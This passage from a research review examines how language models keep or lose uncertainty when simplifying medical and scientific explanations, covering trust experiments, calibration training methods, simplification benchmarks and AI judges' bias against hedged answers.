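Some direct evidence of confusion comes from focus groups described in a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, in which women saw a graph of how far breast screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval on the graph confused the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while the more-educated groups accepted it and generally wanted patients to see it. The groups were small, and a plain sentence might have worked better than a graph. In other studies covered by the review, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign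 of dishonesty and incompetence. So even when the average effect is small, a minority may react badly.

People also interpret probability words differently. They give "possible" a range of meanings, as described earlier, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research that found large mismatches between experts and the public. Such words can also imply advice. "There is a chance of drowsiness" and "drowsiness is unlikely" could both describe a 20% risk, but the first draws attention to the side effect and the second to its absence. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse.

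But numbers don't always make a speaker more credible. In the same experiments, when forecasters had given an event a low probability, using numbers made them more credible if the event happened and less credible if it didn't. For high probabilities, it made no difference whether they used numbers or words. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the direction of a phrase, positive or negative, matters in climate science too.

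Readers can understand a phrase correctly and still be misled if the model chose the wrong one. The models tested by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues often chose phrases that did not rank in the same order as the probabilities they described. Raising the temperature setting improved the ordering slightly but made the models much less consistent. For a patient comparing the risks of two treatments, a number from the source is safer than a phrase the model picks.

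### Some kinds of doubt cost more than others

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from treating all kinds of uncertainty as the same. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by four kinds of uncertainty. The table applies these to drug T, the invented migraine tablet.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects on belief, credibility and intentions |
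|---|---|---|
| A gap in knowledge | "Nobody has tested it beyond 12 weeks" | Mixed |
| A measured margin of error | "Between one and three fewer headache days a month" | Almost always positive or none |
| Disagreement | "Some experts doubt that it works" | Often negative |
| Openness to revision | "Later studies could change this" | Mixed, with few experiments |

Gustafson and Rice say that margins of error never had a negative effect, but their list includes a 1995 study in which giving a range raised trust in the source and lowered ratings of its expertise. They counted statistically significant results without combining effect sizes, and many of the experiments were small or used students. They also excluded experiments on whether readers understood a message correctly, so their review can't show whether uncertainty confuses readers.

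How readers respond to disagreement matters for simple explanations because "experts disagree" is short and easy to understand. In several experiments, messages that presented vaccine safety as disputed made people doubt it more. When nearly all the evidence points one way, a model that adds this phrase for balance misleads the reader as much as one that leaves out a real dispute. One remedy is to say how much evidence supports each side. In a 2015 vaccine experiment, a caveat given with the true weight of the evidence made people more likely to think that scientists were certain.

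Newer meta-analyses, which combine the sizes of effects across studies, mostly find small effects or none. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They found that admitting the limits of knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while describing disagreement had a slightly negative effect (*d* = −0.12).

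Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which individually found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws. The small loss of trust after vague warnings is compatible with this result, because an average across many formats can hide a weak effect of one of them.

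These averages should be treated with some caution because most of the 28 studies used invented situations with no real communicator, and patients may react differently to their own doctor. Researchers also measure uncertainty in many ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies, so two experiments that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

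Most experiments also measure trust right after people read a message, which may be too soon to show the harm of leaving uncertainty out. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement in which a health authority said a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions of the announcement mentioned uncertainty. When the finding later changed, having stated the uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. A confident explanation may therefore seem to work well until it has to be corrected.

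In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a commentary for health communicators, two Canadian government researchers advise considering long-term effects as well as immediate ones. They also suggest mentioning any positive side of uncertainty, such as a growing body of evidence.

### When the speaker is an AI

People respond strongly to uncertainty in an AI's answers. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how the answer began.

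| Start of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. If a model uses these phrases carelessly, people will rely on the wrong answers.

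In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. For each of 40 questions, the 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

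To measure how far people's estimates were from the truth, the researchers grouped answers with similar estimates into bands and calculated:

calibration error = Σ (answers in the band / all answers) × |average estimate − share correct|

Suppose people give 80 answers an average 90% chance of being right, but only 48 (60%) are. They give 20 other answers a 50% chance, and ten are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24.

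With the models' ordinary explanations, this error was much larger for people's estimates than for the models' internal confidence. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Model that answered | By the model's internal confidence | By readers' estimates |
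|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Readers did respond to uncertainty when it was stated. In a second experiment that varied the wording, readers were least confident in explanations that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

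Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them identify the right answers. They scored 54% on that test with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". When a model simplifies an answer, cutting a hedge should therefore make readers more confident, but shortening the explanation should make them less so. Nobody has measured the combined effect.

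Steyvers and colleagues then tested a rule that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence *p*, with two cut-offs, *a* and *b*:

- "I am not sure" if *p* ≤ *a*
- "I am somewhat sure" if *a* < *p* ≤ *b*
- "I am sure" if *p* > *b*

They applied the rule to the data from the second experiment, keeping only the ratings where the wording a participant had seen happened to match it. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matched wording can help, but it comes from a simulation, and no one used a system that followed the rule. The models are also old, and the questions had short factual answers.

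Matching the wording didn't help people choose more correct answers themselves. The multiple-choice questions were hard, and most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI. Across those experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. A patient who reads "I'm not sure" may be better off than these participants, but only if they can ask a pharmacist or doctor.

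Even without a statement of confidence, an explanation can also make people rely more on a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with help from prepared AI responses. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

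According to Kim and colleagues, earlier studies, including Kim's *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), found that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately. In one of these studies, participants rarely clicked on links to sources. Many readers will never open the source, so an important limit belongs in the explanation itself.

### What children do when a speaker is unsure

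Children seem to learn less from a speaker who hedges, as in the word-learning experiment by Sabbagh and Baldwin mentioned earlier. A child who hears "I think it's called a..." may do well to wait for someone who knows, so this may not be a good reason to remove hedges for children. Research cited by Cruz and Lombrozo in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* has found that children, like adults, keep track of who is likely to know what.

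This strategy depends on the speaker hedging when they are more likely to be wrong. Language models are poor at choosing when to hedge, so a child who learns less from every hedged answer would miss some correct ones. If the model never hedges, the child has no warning when it is guessing.

Learning words from an unsure speaker also differs from learning that a question has no known answer. A listener who hears "I think" could still ask someone who might know better, but "nobody knows yet" means there is no such person. Researchers could test whether children understand the difference by giving seven-year-olds the same answer with "I think", with "nobody knows yet", or with neither, then asking how sure they are of it and who could tell them more.

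### Can a false explanation be honest?

Every explanation leaves something out, and teachers often use models they know to be false. A chemistry teacher may draw electrons circling a nucleus, which is wrong but helps beginners understand that atoms have parts. Most twelve-year-olds would learn nothing from a full account. If false models are acceptable, it seems odd to object when an explanation leaves out the word "probably".

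Plain language can even make a gap in an explanation easier to notice. Cruz and Lombrozo gave people circular explanations, such as the claim that crushed candy can give off light because it is crushed. Adding jargon about "charged leptons" made people more satisfied with the explanation, even though it explained nothing more. They assumed the jargon filled the gap.

But leaving out uncertainty differs from the teacher's picture in two ways. The pupil will probably learn a better model in a later lesson, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may never return to the subject. And the teacher's false picture makes a difficult idea easier to grasp, while changing "probably works" to "works" makes the reader more certain without explaining anything about the drug. The teacher can also tell the pupil that the picture is a simplification by adding "this is one way to picture it".

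Leaving out the limits of methods and data can also give people the wrong idea of how science works. *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that playing down these limits makes it harder for people to understand that knowledge can change, as it did for hormone replacement therapy. It acknowledges that scientists are tempted to simplify because an audience might mistake uncertainty for ignorance. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles warns that reporting estimates as absolutes may leave people feeling misled.

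### A test for what can go

A workable test asks whether the omitted qualifier would change what this reader believes about the main point or decides to do. In symbols, keep the qualifier if

|belief with it − belief without it| > *m*, or choice with it ≠ choice without it

where belief is how likely the reader thinks the main point is, and *m* is the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps five percentage points. The test allows a writer to leave out a great deal, but it doesn't allow a writer to drop a side effect just because mentioning it might put the patient off a useful drug. If the side effect would change the patient's decision, it has to stay.

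Suppose a child asks why the dinosaurs died out. The answer "A giant rock from space hit the Earth, and most of the dinosaurs died" leaves out the margin of error on the date and the debate about how much volcanoes contributed. Neither detail would change the child's belief that the impact was the main cause, so the answer can omit both. The word "most" is worth keeping because it is short and birds are living dinosaurs.

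If the child asks what colour *Tyrannosaurus rex* was, the uncertainty is the main point. "It was green" would give the child a false belief, while "Nobody knows for sure" is short and accurate. The model can add that artists have to guess. A rule that removed all doubt from answers to children would ruin this answer, though it would do little harm to the first one.

The same qualifier can matter to one patient and not to another. Suppose two people ask whether drug T would help their frequent migraines. One is 50 and wants to try it for eight weeks, and the other is 70 and expects to take it for years.

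| Qualifier | The 50-year-old | The 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers are 80% certain that it helps | Keep | Keep |
| The study included only adults aged 40 to 65 | Can go | Keep |
| Nobody has tested it beyond 12 weeks | Can go | Keep |
| The study had exactly 120 participants | Can go if the text says it was one small study | Can go if the text says it was one small study |

If readers would otherwise be 95% sure that the tablet works, the first qualifier lowers that to 80%. The age limit wouldn't matter to the 50-year-old, but the 70-year-old may decide to ask a doctor whether the result applies to older people. The time limit matters only to someone who plans to go beyond it.

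In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute much of the alarm that followed to a failure to distinguish between whether something can cause cancer and how much it raises the risk. "Processed meat can cause cancer" is true, but it omits the size of the risk. That could easily change how much processed meat somebody decides to eat, so a simplified explanation should not leave it out.

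The test is harder to apply when the model knows nothing about the reader. The model could ask one question, such as how long the patient expects to take the tablet, or keep every qualifier that would matter to a sizeable share of likely readers. Writers can also misjudge what readers will conclude. A more reliable check than intuition would be to show the explanation to one group with the qualifier and to another without it, then compare their beliefs and choices.

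The test can also allow too much uncertainty to be left out if it is applied to each answer separately. A child might ask a hundred questions, get confident answers that each omit only a minor doubt, and conclude that scientists know everything. Occasionally saying "scientists think so because..." would help prevent that, even if no single answer needs it.

### Too many caveats

Including every possible caveat also harms readers, because it can lead them to disregard correct answers. Suppose a model starts 100 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 60 of them are correct. If people relied on only 4% of the answers, as in the trivia task, regardless of whether they were right, they would use only two or three of the 60 correct ones. They would disregard the rest, even when they needed one to make a decision.

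Needless hedges also make the important ones harder to notice, as noted earlier for Cochrane's wording, and the test justifies cutting them. Suppose an answer about drug T says that the drug "may" help, that migraines "can" be painful and that patients "might" want to read the leaflet. Only the first hedge changes what the patient believes about the drug or decides to do, so the other two can go.

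For the 70-year-old, an answer that keeps only the limits that matter could be:

> This tablet may help. In one small study, people who took it had about two fewer headache days a month than people who took a dummy pill, and the researchers are 80% certain that it works. But the study included no one over 65, and nobody knows whether the tablet still works or is still safe after 12 weeks. It's a good idea to ask your doctor about both before you start.

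## Which instructions, training and tests keep a simple answer honest?

Explicitly instructing a model to preserve the source's level of certainty helps, but in a test by Belem and colleagues, about 40% of rewrites still sounded either more certain or less certain than their source. Training can teach a model to match its wording to its own confidence, and it works much better than prompting. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way still does so when asked for a simple answer. Common tests of simplified text don't score certainty separately, and some of the AI judges used in place of human raters give hedged answers lower scores.

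### Telling the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, one on top of the other. The first was to keep the meaning intact, the second not to add unsupported content, and the third not to change how certain the text was. With all three, the average distortion rate across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The gap between the two tasks shrank from 13.7 points to 1.8, so most of the extra distortion in the news versions seems avoidable, even in a journalistic style.

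The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common. Because the researchers added it last, the experiment can't show how well it would work alone.

Balance is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Suppose that 20 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources by 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, another 20 sound less certain by 0.3, and 60 match. (These numbers are invented.) Two averages describe the result:

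average shift = (1/100) × Σ δ = 0

average error = (1/100) × Σ |δ| = 0.12

The average shift in certainty is zero because the overconfident and overly doubtful rewrites cancel out, yet 40 rewrites are wrong. If a radiologist only suspected pneumonia but the rewrite says the scan shows it, the patient isn't helped by another patient's report being too doubtful. Each reader usually sees only one text, so the goal should be to reduce the average size of the error in either direction.

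Some of the remaining 40% may be mistakes by the judge, but its error rate in the earlier checks was too low to explain most of it. The researchers tested these instructions only on paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings, so the improvement could be much larger or smaller in explanations for patients or children.

Specific instructions do seem to work better than general ones. A request to avoid inaccuracies made research summaries broader in 2025, while a short list of required topics made simplified heart advice more complete, and ChatGPT-4o did well on Cochrane summaries with a detailed prompt. For a simple explanation of a given text, a specific request might read:

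> Explain this text to a ten-year-old. Where it says "may", "probably" or "we don't know", keep that doubt, in easier words if you need to. Say who took part in the study and how long it lasted. Don't add a number or a level of confidence that the text doesn't give.

This wording is untested. The last sentence is meant to prevent invented details, such as the patient totals Claude 2 made up when prompted for them.

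### Checking each rewrite against its source

Belem and colleagues suggest several stronger remedies, none of which they tested. Developers could show the model examples of rewrites that preserve certainty, train it on such rewrites, or penalise it during training for changing the certainty of a source. They could also have the model write several versions and use a second model to reject those that sound more or less certain than the original.

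The last method would help more if errors were random than if they recurred in the same sentences. If each rewrite had an independent 40% chance of distortion, all five versions of a sentence would be distorted only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the checker could nearly always find a good one. But if the model distorted a third of the sentences every time and the rest 10% of the time, the overall rate would still be 40%, and about a third of the sentences would have no good version among the five.

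The truth is probably between these cases, because for some sentences a model seems most likely to write the inflated wording. When every version fails the check, the program could show the reader the original sentence and explain its difficult words.

The checker will also make mistakes, as the judge did in the tests described earlier.

### Teaching a model to say how sure it is

When a model answers from its own knowledge, there is no source to check against, and its wording should reflect its own confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues try to achieve this with a prompt. They borrow the idea of metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and proceed in three steps:

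1. They write a master prompt that describes metacognitive strategies, such as reflecting on how sure one is.
2. A language model uses the master prompt to write shorter calibration prompts.
3. One of these goes into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals. It improved faithfulness scores by up to 61% across 14 models and ten question sets, and people preferred its answers to the comparison answers 83% of the time. The researchers had also tried 12 more familiar strategies, including worked examples, invented personas and permission to use filler words. The best of these raised a model's average score by only about 0.08 over a basic request to express uncertainty, and none helped on every model and question set.

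Faithful uncertainty tuning, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model on hedged versions of its own answers. Developers sample the model's answers to a question, measure how consistent they are, and insert a hedge that fits the level of consistency. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues say the method makes models' hedges better calibrated.

The most elaborate of the three methods appears in Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The training works as follows:

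1. The model answers a question several times and gives every sentence a confidence score.
2. The training program estimates how sure the model is of each sentence from how consistent its sampled answers are.
3. An answer earns more reward if its confidence scores match those estimates. Correct answers, scores that match accuracy and the right format also earn reward.
4. The model predicts how well its confidence scores match the estimates, and the program compares this prediction with the actual match.

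The last step is the metacognitive feedback. The actual match is the share of sentences whose confidence score is close enough to the estimate, and the quality of the model's self-assessment is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

If an answer is more faithful than its group's average, the program multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. For example, two answers might both beat the average by 0.10 and have an actual match of 0.75. If the model predicts a match of 0.75 for the first, *Z* is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.20. If it predicts 0.25 for the second, *Z* is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.175. Training therefore slightly favours the answer whose match the model predicted correctly.

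After training, a separate model turns the confidence scores into words. It receives the answer, a choice of suitable hedges for each sentence, and details such as the preferred style and the intended audience.

The researchers compared the methods on ten question sets, using a revised version of the faithfulness score described earlier, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B), faithfulness | Llama 3.1 (8B), correct answers | Qwen3 (8B), faithfulness | Qwen3 (8B), correct answers |
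|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, with scores turned into words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The prompt and the tuning both helped, but tuning lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17 points. On the older version of the score, a model that always sounded 50% sure would get 0.75, so 0.67 is not impressive. The newer training beat that baseline and worked about equally well whether the model was confident or unsure. It also did better than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), both of which were given a MetaFaith prompt.

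In the paper's headline result, metacognitive feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3, whose score got slightly worse with ordinary training. The gain for Llama 3.1 was 9%.

None of these comparisons included simplified answers. The question sets cover subjects such as general knowledge, science and mathematics, and the training used 2,000 general-knowledge questions. The stage that turns scores into words can take an audience into account, and in 96% of comparisons human raters judged that its hedges suited the context better than those from faithful uncertainty tuning. But nobody checked what a beginner would conclude from those hedges.

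Still, that stage is encouraging for simple answers. The faithfulness score hardly changed, even though Belem and colleagues found a lot of distortion in this kind of rewriting task. One likely reason is that the rewriting model had a list of suitable hedges, so it didn't have to work out how certain each sentence should sound. A developer could give it a list for children, with phrases such as "we're not sure yet", and measure the score again.

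When the task is to simplify a given text, the program would have to reward answers that match the source's certainty instead of the model's own confidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents ask for calibrated honesty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include the rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This is close to the test in the previous section. The Model Spec asks for more explicit warnings when the stakes are high. It also asks for the simplest language that conveys the necessary meaning, and under the rule of thumb that meaning sometimes includes uncertainty.

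The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Training a model with any of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would work against this ranking, because all five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They developed a correction that needs little labelled data and didn't significantly lower the reward models' accuracy on a general benchmark.

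Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It allows Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting while its values stay the same. It also forbids creating false impressions on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may therefore leave a lot out of an answer for a child, but not in order to mislead. That rule is harder to apply when a "may" disappears because the shorter sentence was more probable, since nobody intended the omission. The request for calibration covers that case better.

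### What the usual tests leave out

Researchers need tests that detect when a simplified text has lost the original's uncertainty. The best-known competition, CLEF's *SimpleText*, doesn't test for this directly. Part of a yearly series of shared evaluations, it listed four tasks for 2026: simplifying scientific text, detecting and avoiding invented content, repeating some tasks from earlier years, and sorting articles by research area.

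Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, describes the first two tasks as an entrant. In the first, systems simplify sentences or whole abstracts from Cochrane reviews, and the organisers score the results with SARI. Condrey's best entry used Claude Sonnet 4 and scored highest of the sentence-level systems. Condrey prompted the model to keep the meaning and the numbers of studies and participants, but to delete statistical details such as confidence intervals.

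Cochrane's plain-language summaries also leave out such details, so deleting them tends to raise the SARI score. One example in Condrey's prompt removes a risk ratio of 0.20 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.32. In plain words, the treatment cut the risk by about 80%, and the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 68% to 88%. A lay reader could follow that range, and experiments on trust suggest that stating it would reduce trust only slightly.

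Condrey's pipeline also writes five versions of each sentence and picks the best, much as a certainty checker would. It scores them on length, the share of source words kept, use of typical Cochrane vocabulary, and how short the words are. For example, "The drug probably reduces the risk of stroke" could become "The drug reduces the risk of stroke" or "The drug probably cuts the risk of stroke". Both keep the same share of source words, but the first is closer to the target length and has shorter words on average. Unless the vocabulary score reverses the order, the pipeline picks the first, which omits "probably". Replacing one of the four scores with a comparison of certainty would fix this without changing the rest of the system.

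The second task concerns errors in simplified text, which the organisers sort into five types: leaked instructions, ungrounded injections, failed generation, repetition and grounded overgeneration. These mostly describe text that shouldn't be there, and none is specifically for a dropped "may". Condrey's detector could probably learn to find such omissions, because it checks whether a simplified sentence follows from the source, and "the drug reduces strokes" doesn't follow from "the drug may reduce strokes". But the detector is trained on labelled examples, so the labels would have to count a dropped "may" as an error.

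Other evaluations have the same gap. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) used simplicity, accuracy, completeness and brevity as its main criteria. A strict rater might mark down a missing hedge under accuracy, but readers couldn't tell from the scores how often that happened. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) points out that SARI and reading-grade formulas give no direct evidence that a text's intended readers find it clear or trustworthy.

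### Simplifications that experts corrected

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), a small collection from Dresden, addresses the strength of claims. GPT-4o mini simplified summaries of computer science papers, and readers from other technical fields compared each result with the original, in no fixed order. They found the AI version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments and simpler in 70.

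Computer scientists next edited 47 of the summaries, using the readers' notes on difficult words. Under their guidelines, they had to keep technical terms needed for accuracy and preserve the strength and scope of the scientific claims. Im and Färber don't report how often the AI version had changed a claim's strength, so the collection can't provide an error rate.

The printed examples do contain a few changes. One original summary says a computer dictionary's entries are "not suitable" for generating sentences directly. The AI version says "it is not easy" to use them this way, which makes a limitation sound like an inconvenience. The expert changed it back to "not directly suitable". In another example, the original says a program that analyses grammar scored 86.6%, which it calls comparable to another program's score. The AI version adds that the program "performed quite well". Neither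 change involves a hedge such as "may".

The AI versions scored better than the experts' edits on automatic measures. They had a lower reading grade (12.1 against 13.0) and a higher score on a form of SARI that uses no human references (47 against 34). They also scored 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 0.35 for the experts' edits. An overlap that high would mean that most of the AI versions were nearly copies, which is hard to reconcile with the thoroughly reworded examples in the paper.

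The readers did not rate the experts' versions, so they may have found those versions harder to read. The 47 edited summaries are also too few to train a model on their own, but they could serve as examples in a prompt, or as a template for a larger collection in which the editors label every change they make to a claim's strength.

### AI judges and hedged answers

Developers increasingly use language models to score other models' answers. If the scoring models give hedged answers lower scores, a developer who picks the highest-scoring system may end up with the one that hedges least.

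Some older AI judges were clearly biased against hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, sometimes adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to the model's answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. The acceptance rate of the small Llama 3 (8B) fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Human judges were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones.

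The bias against hedging could reverse a comparison between systems. With Llama 3 (70B) as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%. Some of these hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound like refusals, so gentler ones might have lowered the win rate less.

Later AI judges vary widely in how easily assertive wording sways them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs of answers to make the better one sound less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of the verdicts it had got right before the rewriting. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically as a judge, reversed 68.4%. Seven reward models reversed between 6.3% and 28.1%.

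The newest results look much better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges choose between a correct answer in tentative language and a wrong one presented as definitively established. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 (26B) 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt raised the two lower figures to about 96%.

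These results don't settle the question for simplification, where both versions may be true. A judge comparing "the drug may reduce strokes" with "the drug reduces strokes" can't choose between them by picking the correct answer, since the drug may well work. It could score 99% on the test by Yin and colleagues and still choose the unhedged sentence every time. It would be better to give the judge the source and ask which version stays closer to the source's level of certainty.

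### An experiment that changes only the audience

The missing experiment would keep the question and evidence the same and change only the intended reader. Researchers could start with 120 questions about treatments, each taken from a recent Cochrane review, with 30 for each level of certainty of evidence from high to very low. Before seeing any answers, medical experts would list the limits in each review that matter for a decision, such as "no one over 65 took part".

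A model would receive the review's abstract and the question, followed by "Answer for a doctor" or "Answer for a ten-year-old". Nothing else in the prompt would differ. Five answers to each version of each question would give 1,200 answers. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with both answers fixed at 150 words, to separate the effect of audience from that of length. A third run would omit the abstract to test how the model answers from memory.

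Next, annotators would split the answers into claims and match them across the two versions. "Drug T may reduce headache frequency" and "this tablet might help with bad headaches" would count as the same claim. A judge would compare how certain the two claims in each pair sound, seeing each pair in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did. The judge could probably tell from the style which version was written for a child, so the researchers should first test it on child-friendly sentences in which they had added or removed hedges themselves, and compare its judgments with those of human readers.

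The experiment should score omissions separately. It also needs a control, because a model words its answer differently each time. Comparing two answers written for a doctor would show how much the answers vary when the audience stays the same.

The results might look like this. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.

| Compared with one answer for a doctor | Another answer for a doctor | Answer for a ten-year-old |
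|---|---|---|
| Matched claims that sound surer | 6% | 9% |
| Matched claims that sound less sure | 6% | 5% |
| Important limits that are missing | 10% | 60% |

In this case, the remaining claims would sound only slightly surer than in the control, and a study that counted hedges would miss most of the damage, which would come from the omitted limits. If the figure fell from 60% to 15% when both answers had 150 words, length would be the main cause, and allowing longer answers would help more than asking for more hedges.

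The researchers would also have to score both versions against the review itself, because the doctor's answer might already overstate the evidence.

Finally, the researchers would test whether the differences affect what readers believe. They would randomly assign adults without medical training to read one of the two versions, then ask how likely it is that the treatment works. Because the two groups would be similar, any difference in belief would come from the text. Experts who had read the full review would answer the same question, and their answers would serve as the standard for what the evidence supports. A smaller study with children, using simpler questions, could follow.

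| Certainty of evidence | Experts' belief that it works | Readers of the doctor's answer | Readers of the child's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Low | 60% | 66% | 88% |
| Very low | 50% | 55% | 82% |

Here the child's answer would work well for treatments with strong evidence and badly for the others. Its readers' belief would drop by only 11 points from the strongest evidence to the weakest, compared with 37 for readers of the doctor's answer and 45 for the experts. The researchers should also report the average size of readers' errors, because readers who believe too much and those who believe too little can cancel out in an average, just as rewrites can.

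Readers would also answer a question about a known unknown, like the one suggested earlier for plain-language summaries. Someone who concludes from the child's answer that the tablet still works after 12 weeks believes something that isn't in the review.

The same set-up could test the remedies. For half of the requests to explain something to a ten-year-old, the researchers would either add the instruction to preserve certainty or use a model trained to preserve it. Everything else would stay the same. A remedy would succeed if readers' beliefs moved closer to the experts' and ten-year-olds could still follow the answer.
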